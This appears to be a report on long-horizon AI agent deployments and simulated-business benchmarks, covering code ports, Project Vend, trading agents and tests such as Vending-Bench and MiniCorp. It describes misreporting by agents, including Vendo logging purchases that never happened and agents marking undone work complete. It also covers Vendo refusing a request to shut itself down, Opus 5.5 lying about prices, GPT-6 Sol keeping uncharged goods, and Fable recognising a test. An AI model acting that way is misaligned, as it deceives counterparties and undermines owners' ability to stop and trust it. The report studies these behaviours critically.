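GitHub used its coding assistant, Copilot, to port Copilot's harness to Rust. The harness runs the assistant's sessions, tools and model calls. Toub (2026), the Microsoft engineer who led the work, argues in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was impractical before agents. The port produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust, and he estimates that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

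GitHub promoted the port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this only narrowly true, because Toub's teammates connected the new code to other software and reviewed the work. Downie (2026) reports in *Making the migration affordable* that GitHub ran its existing end-to-end tests against the new code throughout. Toub split one part of the port among 15 agent sessions, each with its own copy of the code.

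InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the port took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, which are sets of changes that colleagues can review before adding them to the main program. Toub estimates that it took about $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of his time, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026).

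Three 40-hour weeks is less than an hour for each of the 128 pull requests, which added more than 6,000 lines on average. Toub can't have read all of that closely, and Jovanović notes that no human read every line. Tests and Toub's teammates therefore did much of the checking, but the cost estimate omits the teammates' hours.

Bun had about 780,000 lines of Rust by July, so the two ports were similar in size. Model costs were also similar, but GitHub's port took nine times as long. Sumner replaced everything at once, whereas GitHub replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases along the way. The difference is smaller if measured to the point when people were using the new code, since Claude Code adopted Bun's port about six weeks after the work began. GitHub's fourteen weeks mostly reflect how gradually the company wanted to change a working product, and aren't evidence that its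 agents could sustain a longer effort than Sumner's.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

OpenAI's best-known mathematical result used far more agents and took even less time. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 agents found the company's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof.

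If every agent ran the whole time, the total was

10,000 × 88 = 880,000 agent-hours

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so this is about 100 agent-years in under four days, or 440 human working years of 2,000 hours each. People would not necessarily have needed that long to produce the proof, because many of the agents may have explored dead ends or repeated each other's work.

OpenAI's proof probably cost millions of dollars. Bun's port would have taken about 17,000 agent-hours, at nearly $10 each, if all 64 copies of Claude had run without a break for eleven days. At that rate, the proof would have cost about $8.6 million. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, since OpenAI used different models and doesn't pay its own public prices.

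How much people contributed is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. It also says the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. Checking the proof by computer can't settle the dispute, because it can confirm only that the proof is correct. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the direction, which is the part of research that agents have done least.

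The case is impressive evidence of what many agents can do together on a hard problem, but it does not show whether an agent can keep to an objective for weeks, because none had to do so for even four days.

### A shop that learned to make money

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to the instructions quoted in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7. For about a month it chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge and played the part of the wholesaler.

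Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

An employee questioned why Claudius gave Anthropic's staff a 25% discount when they were nearly all of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. This failure is directly relevant to long objectives because Claudius lost a decision about how to make a profit, even though the goal of making one was still in its instructions.

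Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports better results in the second phase. The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared over time. Anthropic had switched Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and had given it a customer database, better web search, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost.

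One of the most effective changes was a fixed procedure that required Claudius to research both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both became more realistic. Adding a separate agent to make T-shirts and other branded goods also helped, partly because the work was clearly divided, according to Anthropic.

A third agent, Seymour Cash, served as chief executive and was supposed to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gave up an item's full price. Cash rejected more than a hundred requests to be lenient with customers and approved about eight times as many. On some nights, Cash and Claudius exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic suspects the business made money in spite of Cash, which ran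 on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

People remained closely involved. Claudius could not pay for anything itself, so it had to go to a person before every purchase. Staff also stepped in when the agents were ready to sign a contract for future delivery of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids, and when Claudius offered someone a security job at less than California's minimum wage. Anthropic does not count the hours this took.

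Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions at around the same time, so it is hard to say which change caused the improvement. Claudius may also have had an easier job, because Anthropic's employees had grown tired of pressing it for discounts.

### Stores and cafés with human staff

By mid-2026, Andon Labs had moved on to full-sized stores and cafés. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each has a lead agent and other agents that handle purchasing, messages and deliveries. To find a barista, one café's lead agent advertised the job, read applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. A café in Sweden passed a government labour inspection.

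Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says these businesses have no human decision-makers, though they do have human workers. At Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent called Luna hired two full-time staff, whose legal employer is Andon Labs. The company guarantees their pay and promises that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. The agents therefore mostly replace a manager, while Andon Labs keeps some of the most important decisions.

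Petersson said of the vending business, "I don't actually think humans can do much better," but Lichtenberg's June account includes no sales or profit figures to support this. A store can stay open for months while losing money if its owner considers it an experiment. Petersson was more cautious about stores and cafés, which he called messier because they involve contractors, staff and city regulators.

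About 25 Fortune journalists asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference, and they also tried to trick it. Vendo refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It ordered everything in a rush the night before, and the supplies arrived just in time.

One journalist asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a person, and it refused. Refusing a stranger may have been right, since otherwise any customer could shut the agent down. But the refusal shows why an owner needs a way to stop an agent without its agreement.

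### Trading rules that lasted eight days

The most detailed record of human correction comes from AllPath, a trading agent that has run since August 2026 on live market prices with simulated money. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) covers the agent's first seven and a half weeks. Zhang, the study's first author, also operates the agent. Ordinary code watches the market and applies trading rules. Each night, a model reviews the day and may propose changes to those rules.

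For the first two and a half weeks, Zhang had to approve every proposal from the nightly review. He approved four of the six and rejected two, taking a median of 8.8 hours to decide. One approved change fixed a serious error in a rule that compared percentages with decimals and so placed no limit on how much the agent could buy. The two he rejected had passed the code's checks, but he expected semiconductor shares to fall back and preferred to wait.

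For the next five weeks, revisions took effect within about two minutes if they passed automatic checks. The checks covered, among other things, whether the file had changed since the agent read it and whether the agent was trying to expand its own authority. All 56 revisions passed. They added 19 rules, 11 of which Zhang later removed, after a median of eight days.

Four of the 11 removals concerned a single rule, which the agent added to four strategies on 31 August and Zhang removed from all of them on 8 September, so one decision has a large influence on the median. Zhang also points out that he might remove a rule for reasons other than its being wrong. On the other hand, the study ended on 2 October, so he had little time to reconsider rules from late September. Changes to existing rules lasted better, as nobody restored an earlier value for any of the 67 conditions the agent edited.

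Zhang was still involved in about half of the proposed changes during the "autonomous" weeks. The nightly review made 56 revisions, while another 57 proposals came through his chats with the agent and waited for his approval.

Zhang also found problems that every automatic check had missed. Four strategies sat inactive for days with their loss protection off, while every screen showed them as normal. In another case, the software recorded nonexistent orders as submitted, and five trading rules switched off as if they had completed their task. Zhang noticed this by reading the log. Vendo's records contained the same kind of error, as did the records of delegated jobs that the Agent Board marked "done".

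AllPath's study does not report returns, so readers can't tell whether Zhang's corrections made or saved money. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) do report returns in a longer study, *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*. They tracked four agents for six and a half months at their company, Hygentra AI, which sells trading agents. The agents closed 2,627 positions, 82% of them simulated, and gained an average of 0.05% per trade after fees. People had written the strategies and risk rules.

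These agents kept 97.5% of their total losses within the limits they had declared. The busiest agent also followed its rules but still lost money on the average trade. An automatic limit can show that an agent obeyed its strategy, but not that the strategy was good. The limits can also fail, as they did from 13 to 25 August, when a configuration setting disabled the software that was supposed to close losing trades.

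### How the cases compare

| Case | Objective | Calendar span | Agents | Checks | What people did | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Port a program to Rust | 11 days | Up to 64 at once | Compiler, tests, reviewing agents | One engineer supervised and revised instructions | About $165,000 | In use; 19 known regressions, now fixed |
| GitHub | Port Copilot's harness to Rust | 14.5 weeks | 15 sessions on one part; total unknown | Existing tests and human review | One engineer led; teammates connected and reviewed code | About $120,000, plus three weeks of the leader's time | Over 800,000 lines in production |
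| Navier–Stokes | Solve a mathematical problem | 88 hours | About 10,000 | Computer check of the proof | In dispute | Unknown | Proved |
| Project Vend, first phase | Run a shop at a profit | About a month | 1 | Cash balance, customers' comments | Restocked, acted as wholesaler, corrected errors | Unknown | Lost money |
| Project Vend, second phase | The same, in three cities | Several months | 3 | Cost records and required price research | Approved purchases, restocked, stopped bad deals | Unknown | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
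| Andon Labs' stores and cafés | Run a business | No end date | A lead agent and several others at each | Sales, official inspections | Served customers; Andon Labs employs the staff | Unknown | Operating in June 2026; profit unknown |
| AllPath | Manage simulated investments | 7.5 weeks, still running | Several, with separate roles | Automatic limits and file checks | Approved or removed changes, found hidden faults | Incomplete records | 11 of 19 added rules removed; returns unknown |
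| Hygentra | Trade by set strategies | 6.5 months | 4 | Automatic loss and position limits | Wrote the strategies and risk rules | Unknown | Small average gain; one agent lost money |

The three jobs with a fixed end and a strong automatic check all succeeded, while the open-ended businesses have a much more mixed record. This fits the sceptics' view that agents do best on work with clear limits, but the comparison is unfair. Claudius ran on models from 2025, while Sumner's agents used one from a year later. Claudius also had customers who enjoyed tricking it, a problem the agents that ported Bun didn't face. And a company that abandons a port after two bad weeks probably won't write about it, while Anthropic set up its shop partly to find out what would go wrong.

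A few smaller cases suggest that a good check matters more than an end date, though the evidence is thin. Vendo's conference order had a fixed end but no reliable check on whether it had bought each item, and it nearly failed. Bun's team now runs an open-ended search for bugs. A program feeds strange inputs to Bun day and night and passes any failure to Claude, which proposes a repair for a person to review. By July this had led to about 15 proposed repairs. Holloran's agent, which maintained eight software projects for five months, also had tests and a person who reviewed its work.

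The speed of the check is important because a mistake does harm for as long as it stays in place. On average,

mistakes in force = mistakes made per day × days until correction

In about 36 days, AllPath's agent added 11 rules that Zhang later removed. If each stayed for about eight days, two or three were in force on a typical day. If a coding agent made 100 mistakes a day, over 300 times AllPath's rate, but tests caught each one within ten minutes, fewer than one would be active at a time on average. Bun's agents had 16,000 compiler errors to fix at one point, and none of those could reach a user.

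Good checks may also explain why agents reviewed each other well at Bun and badly in the shop. In both places, the reviewer and the worker ran on the same or similar models. Bun's reviewers only had to find faults in a piece of code, which the compiler and tests then checked. Seymour Cash had to judge whether a refund was good business, and had no quick way to find out if it was wrong. A vendor who proposes to replace human supervisors with a second agent should therefore explain what will catch the errors that both agents make.

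A shop or portfolio run by an agent needs human supervision for as long as it operates, though the cases don't show that such open-ended work needs more attention each day. Sumner probably watched his agents more closely than Zhang watched his, but Sumner's supervision largely ended when the port was finished, apart from repairs and reviews. If a shop manager spends two hours a week correcting an agent, that adds up to 100 hours after fifty weeks, and the next year will take as many hours unless the agent improves. Project Vend suggests that it can improve, though people made most of the improvements.

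For vendors, the ports are excellent evidence that companies can hand agents software projects that were once too expensive to attempt. They provide little evidence about Hunter's quarter of sales work, which has an end date but no test the agent can use to check, a day after sending an email, whether it was a mistake.

### What a deployment claim should publish

Each of these cases supplies part of a good record. A company that announces a long deployment could combine them.

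| What to publish | Why a reader needs it | A useful example |
|---|---|---|
| The original instructions and every later change | Later instructions may contain much of the solution | Anthropic quoted Claudius's instructions, and Sumner described his corrections |
| Calendar span, total run time and the number of agents working at once | "Three months" may describe a slow release schedule | Sumner published his commits hour by hour |
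| All attempts, including those the company abandoned | One success in twenty attempts is a different result from one in one | Sumner reported his false starts |
| Hours worked by everyone involved, including reviewers and shop staff | The leader's time may be a small part of the total | Toub estimated his own three weeks |
| Each correction, who made it and how long the mistake had been in place | A late correction may cost more than several early ones | Zhang gave the delay for the rules he removed |
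| What the checks covered and what they missed | Agents can pass every test and still break something | Sumner counted the regressions that got past Bun's tests |
| The full cost and the result, with a comparison | A shop may make money only because nobody charges it for help | Hygentra reported gains after fees and included the agent that lost money |

For open-ended work, a weekly count of human hours would be more useful than a total. It would show whether the agent is taking over more of the job, with hours falling as the business grows, or continues to need the same amount of supervision.

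Before the work begins, the company should also choose a date for judging the result that is late enough for mistakes to surface. Zhang took up to 17 days to remove a rule, and Bun's regressions came to light after its tests passed. For a sales agent, the date should fall after the next renewal, once customers who disliked its emails have had a chance to leave.

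## Agents running a simulated company for a year

In a simulated company, software simulates the customers and suppliers, so a simulated year takes hours and researchers can give many models the same objective several times. Builders and sceptics disagree about whether agents stay consistent over hundreds of linked decisions when mistakes become apparent late. Most repeated measurements of this consistency come from such simulations.

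### A year of online selling, day by day

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), published in August by a team based mainly at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, is one of the most detailed tests. It gave agents ¥100,000 and a merchant's account on a simulated Chinese marketplace, and their goal was to end the year with as much money as possible. The market has 6,886 products and 576 suppliers, which the researchers derived from Alibaba's shopping sites. An agent can run up to four shops. It never sees what a product costs the supplier or how many customers want it, so it has to search, bargain and experiment.

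The simulated working day lasts 600 minutes, from 08:00 to 18:00, and nearly every action takes time. Checking the bank balance takes 10 minutes, and opening a shop takes 60 minutes. Sending a message takes 30 minutes, whether it goes to one supplier or ten. An agent that checks its balance, opens a shop and sends one message to ten suppliers has used 100 minutes, which leaves time for 16 more messages.

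At 08:00 the next day, the software charges running and storage costs, turns the previous day's demand into orders and cancels any order the agent failed to ship within two days. It also pays out money from older sales, delivers stock and updates each shop's reputation. The agent receives the day's news and a warning if it can't cover its daily costs, but finding out what sold takes more minutes. Mistakes can therefore stay hidden for a long time. An agent that buys too many coats in March pays to store them every night and may have no cash left for a big promotion in June.

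The agent also loses part of its own history. When the transcript reaches 120,000 tokens, the software deletes the oldest messages and results until it has freed about 60,000. It keeps the original instructions and the two newest exchanges, and the agent receives an explanation of the process in advance. The software leaves no summary of what it deletes, unlike the compaction in many commercial products. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the year in 432 turns and added about 1,058 tokens in each. At an even pace, it would have reached the limit after three months and lost roughly the first seven weeks of its history. The software made 1,495 deletions across 90 runs, or about 17 a run.

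The agent can keep up to 20 notes, each with a title and some text, which remain after older events drop out of its transcript. If a supplier sends faulty goods in February, the complaint will be gone from the transcript by June. The agent will then avoid that supplier only if it wrote a note about the problem, kept the note when it tidied the others, and reread it before ordering.

The main score is the agent's total assets at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. GPT-5.6 Sol came first of 18 models with ¥1,431,425, about 14 times what it started with. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max-Preview led the models with downloadable weights, with ¥416,252. Alibaba has a conflict of interest in ranking its own model, though the team published its code. Four models went bankrupt in some of their runs.

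### Results from the other tests

These tests build on *Vending-Bench*, in which an agent runs a single vending machine. Backlund and Petersson (February 2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but that every model had some runs that failed. In these runs, models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered.

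Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the harder sequel, starts the agent with $500 and charges it $2 a day. Suppliers may overcharge, switch the goods or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds at any time. Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, finished with an average of $8,018. By September, GPT-6 Astra had the best score, $15,515.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results for three more models. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, and its model fees for the simulated year were $104, compared with $810 for Astra. Grok 4.7 made $10,537. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the older Opus 5's $11,182, but each model had only five or six runs, so that gap may be due to chance.

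Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The best score has risen by about $822 a month, and at that pace would take nearly five more years to reach the human estimate. METR's time horizons have grown much faster, but they measure task length rather than profit, and the number of customers limits how much one vending machine can earn.

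Three other groups built simulated companies in which the effects of a decision take longer to appear. In April, *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 12 models a start-up with $200,000 and a fixed staff. The agent chooses contracts and assigns employees, whose pay rises with every job they finish. About a third of the clients are dishonest. They offer attractive fees, but once the agent accepts, the software adds so much work that the deadline is almost impossible to meet. Missing a deadline costs the company 35% of the advertised fee.

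*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates 500 days at a software company that starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients. The strongest agents wrote programs to forecast cancellations and cash, but a simple program that followed fixed rules beat every model. Its rules may contain knowledge of the market that the agents had to discover.

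*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) had eight models each run a simulated online shop for 365 days. Each model did three runs with each of two harnesses, for a total of 48 runs. The shop buys a product from its supplier only after a customer has ordered it, so a bad product can bring in orders today and refunds weeks later. The researchers also gave the job to three people who had never run an online shop.

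| Test | Starting money | Best average result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | $500 | GPT-6 Astra, $15,515 | About $63,000, an estimate for a strong human strategy |
| YC-Bench | $200,000 | Claude Opus 4.6, $1.27 million | Seven of 12 models finished below $200,000 |
| CEO-Bench | $1 million | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 passed $1 million in their best runs | A rule-based program beat every model |
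| MerchantBench | ¥2,000 and a ¥1,000 deposit | Qwen3.7-Max, ¥59,460 | People, ¥217,610; a rule-based program, ¥24,480 |
| E-Commerce Bench | ¥100,000 | GPT-5.6 Sol, ¥1,431,425 | Four of 18 models went bankrupt in some runs |

The human result in MerchantBench deserves the most weight because it was measured, and the people tested were beginners. They finished with 3.7 times as much as the best combination of model and harness. Six of the 16 combinations did worse than a program that checks the shop once a day and fills empty places from a market report. The tests used models from mid-2026, and the leading models have since improved.

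### Memory

Suppose a supplier keeps the money for an order but sends only half the goods, and a month later the agent buys from the same supplier again. The agent may have forgotten the loss, believed an excuse, left itself no time to find another supplier, or decided to switch and never done so. These problems need different remedies, even though the bank balance looks the same in each case.

A full context window probably did not cause the breakdowns of 2025, although they looked like forgetfulness. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and when the context window filled up. This kind of collapse has decreased the most. Andon Labs reports that the best models on Vending-Bench 2 use their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year and show no sign of decline. Grok 4.3 ended its year with $35, less than a tenth of its starting money, while Grok 4.7 made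 more than $10,000.

Agents still struggle to write useful notes. In YC-Bench, the agent can see only its last 20 turns and a scratchpad, and He and colleagues found that scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success. Only six of the 30 runs whose notes they classified kept a list of clients worth working with. An agent that forgets which clients cheated it will probably work for them again, because dishonest clients pay so well.

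Newer models still make little use of what they have learned. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 cases in which an agent bought the same item from the same honest supplier again. A human buyer would start from the last price and push for a little less, but 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of bringing prices down over the year. This measure is a bit unfair to models that bargained hard the first time, because they had less room to improve. Still, the last price paid would fit in one of the 20 notes.

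The harness can also affect results substantially. MerchantBench's simpler harness gives the model little beyond the shop's tools, while the other, Hermes, adds memory, planning and the ability to run code. Hermes raised final assets by 53% on average and almost tripled those of Qwen3.7-Max, though Kimi K2.6 did slightly worse with it. Because Hermes adds several features at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

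### Planning for late results

An agent in CEO-Bench can save money by cutting customer support, but customers leave weeks later, and the company's reputation then suffers even among people who never had a problem. Chen and colleagues describe how three models handled such delays. Claude Opus 4.7 cut spending early and tried to preserve its cash. Opus 4.8 experimented widely at first, then became passive once it had a financial cushion, and lost all its customers partway through the simulation. Fable 5 had fewer customers but kept them, and it was still adjusting its strategy late in the run.

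An agent advertising a new product must lose money before it makes any. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MiniCorp*, studied this in October with an online seller staffed entirely by agents. The agents all run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and each has a permanent role, such as supply, advertising or finance. They message one another and propose decisions, which an agent acting as chief executive approves or rejects. A new product appears low in search results because nobody has bought it yet. Advertising brings the first sales, which gradually raise its position. In a separate test of the market, each extra dollar of advertising brought back only 53 cents within the measured period, so a firm that judged by early results would stop advertising.

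They then ran the firm twice from the same starting point. In one run, they told the chief executive and the heads of advertising and finance to tolerate short-term advertising losses in order to learn about the market and build future sales.

| Over 26 weeks | With long-term guidance | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on advertising | about $1,700 | about $50 |
| Revenue | about $31,000 | less than $200 |
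| Gross profit after advertising | $1,913 | a loss of $7 |

The profits leave out refunds, written-off stock and overheads, and one run of each kind is weak evidence. The guidance also nearly gave the agents the answer. The comparison shows that agents can stick to a patient policy for months when somebody states it, and that these agents did not adopt one on their own.

The agents did show initiative where results came quickly. In the guided run, an agent noticed which search phrases led to sales and, without being told to, added them to a phone charger's title. Weekly sales of the charger rose from 91 to 189 at the same price. The effect of a new title is visible within a week or two, whereas evidence that advertising is worthwhile takes months to appear. For the manager with forty stalled deals, the lesson is to tell the agent which early losses she will accept.

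The agents also struggled to set priorities. In one scenario, Zeng and colleagues gave the firm four urgent problems and time to address only one. Three were conspicuous but would have done limited damage if ignored, while the fourth, a bad supplier for the fastest-selling product, would keep getting worse. In both runs, the agents worked on the most conspicuous problem.

Among the models that did best on CEO-Bench, Fable 5 adapted for longer than Opus 4.7, which suggests that planning is improving. But no model has yet outperformed the rules, so the improvement is from a low level.

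### Follow-through

MerchantBench directly measures whether an agent keeps working. The agent gets a chance to act every 12 simulated hours, or 60 times in 30 days. For each run, Shi and colleagues found the 30-day stretch in which the agent used the smallest share of its chances. The human sellers used all 60 even in their least active stretch. With the simple harness, GPT-5.6 Sol used an average of 99% in that stretch, Claude Opus 4.8 used 45%, and Qwen3.7-Max used 11%, or about seven chances.

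The combination that made the most money, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, was not constantly active. In its quietest month, it used only 22% of its chances to act. Its results varied a lot between runs, so it may also have been lucky. The activity measure counts any kind of action, so an agent can be active all year without carrying out its earlier decisions.

In MiniCorp, the agent in charge of supply noticed 19 products on sale with none in stock and asked the agent in charge of demand to pause them. The demand agent sent back long replies full of data and marked the request as complete, but paused nothing. The Agent Board also recorded failed jobs as "done", but because of a software error rather than an agent's mistake.

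Zeng and colleagues also tested ten kinds of shock, each in two eight-week runs. They counted a run as successful if the firm proposed the right action and the chief executive approved it, which happened in 11 of the 20 runs. In four others, the firm did part of what was needed. For instance, when a supplier began to ship faulty goods, the agents inspected it in the first week and held back stock, but they did not replace the supplier in either run.

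Agents now rarely stop work altogether. In October, though, it was still common for them to stop halfway through a job or report it as finished when it wasn't, at least with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Judgement under uncertainty

GPT-5.6 Sol ran its shop in MerchantBench steadily but with poor commercial judgement. With the simple harness, it made 7,257 tool calls, compared with 8,311 for the human sellers, and hardly ever missed a chance to act, yet it finished with less than a fifth of their money. Sol kept a 51% margin on 996 orders, while the human sellers accepted 35% on 9,442. Higher prices and a poor choice of products may each explain part of the difference.

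Dishonest clients and suppliers test whether an agent can tell from a few bad experiences if it was cheated or unlucky. In YC-Bench, failure to recognise dishonest clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies, and half of the models accepted these clients' contracts more often than they would have by choosing at random.

Newer models have not clearly improved at avoiding supplier fraud. About a quarter of the suppliers in E-Commerce Bench turn fraudulent. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most money but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud, while Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first with middling profits. Sol evidently earned enough elsewhere to absorb the losses, but a real business might not if one of the frauds involved its largest order of the year.

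An agent can also be too suspicious. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2 in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese summary of a post by Andon Labs. Fable treated a supplier's closure as a trap and customer complaints as test questions. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly.

### Whether a simulated market can be trusted

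Fable had good reason to be suspicious, because it recalled the paper that describes the test, including that each product has a reference price and a set sensitivity to price. Its low score may therefore reflect how it behaves in a test it recognises more than how it would run a shop. The opposite problem is just as likely, since a model that recalls how the market works could score too high. Researchers can reduce this problem by changing the market and keeping the new version secret.

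Agents can also exploit the simulation without recognising it. Chen and colleagues object that Vending-Bench's suppliers are language models, which may reward promises that no real business would believe. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. Real buyers bluff too, but a real wholesaler knows roughly what its rivals charge. Scores partly measure how willing a model is to lie, though a model can do well without lying. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra, which holds the top score, never lied, while GPT-6 Sol did and also kept goods that suppliers forgot to charge for.

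E-Commerce Bench avoids this weakness by setting every price with fixed rules and using a language model only to word the supplier's answers, so the agent can't get a better price by charming the supplier. But fixed rules are regular in ways that real markets aren't, and an agent can learn these regularities. Zeng and colleagues call this simulator overfitting and point out that it can happen without any intention to cheat.

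The team tried to guard against this by comparing MiniCorp's market with published studies of real ones. A 10% change in price changed demand by about 30%, close to the published figures. After a two-week shortage, a product sold below its usual rate long after it was restocked, because it had slipped down the search results. These checks are sensible, and few other simulations have similar ones. The team has yet to repeat them in independently generated versions of the market.

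Perhaps the biggest simplification is that the agent has a single number to maximise. Vending-Bench 2 tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" after one year. A refund late in the year lowers that balance, and the goodwill it earns is worth nothing once the simulation ends. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 both refused refunds. In CEO-Bench, the score is cash on hand, so an agent can pass $1 million with hardly any customers left, which a real owner would not call a success. The sales manager wants to close deals this quarter, but she also wants customers to renew next year and staff to stay, and her priorities may change within weeks.

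An agent can also finish a simulated year in hours. A run of E-Commerce Bench takes 1,000 to 4,000 actions, which would last about three to 11 hours if each takes ten seconds. The simulated market also doesn't change while the agent decides what to do. The tests therefore measure consistency over many linked decisions, but not how an agent copes with the software updates and edited records that occur during a real quarter.

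### Simulated profits and real ones

Andon Labs has begun to collect evidence that could settle how informative the simulations are. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with real money that the company published on 5 December. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The agents had bank accounts, debit cards and websites, and could take payments from customers.

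All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money. One printed funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503. Another, called Santa Picked Up, made four sales and lost $177. Astra's businesses sold nothing but had the smallest average loss, $89, because they spent little.

Seventy-seven hours is too short to judge a new business. Project Vend's shop also lost money before it improved, and MiniCorp's guided firm had weak returns for weeks before its advertising paid off, so it too would have looked like a failure after three days. Astra spent an average of $65 on advertising for each business, similar to the $50 that MiniCorp's unguided firm spent. Spending that little over a few days could be caution or timidity, and only a longer test would show which.

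If models ranked similarly in simulated and real businesses, a company could use simulations to choose between them cheaply before risking money on a real business. Three models are too few to show that the rankings are related, since two unrelated rankings of three match one time in six. Even a perfect match would not show whether the top model would make a profit, because the models could rank in the same order while all losing money in the real business.

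The simulation would be more convincing if the same change also helped real businesses. Researchers could start 20 similar real businesses, give half of them MiniCorp's advice about early advertising losses, and run them all for 26 weeks. If the advised businesses earned more, as the simulated one did, the simulation would have captured something about why agents fail. If the advice made no difference or lost money, developers who train agents in such simulated markets would be teaching them habits that don't work with real customers.
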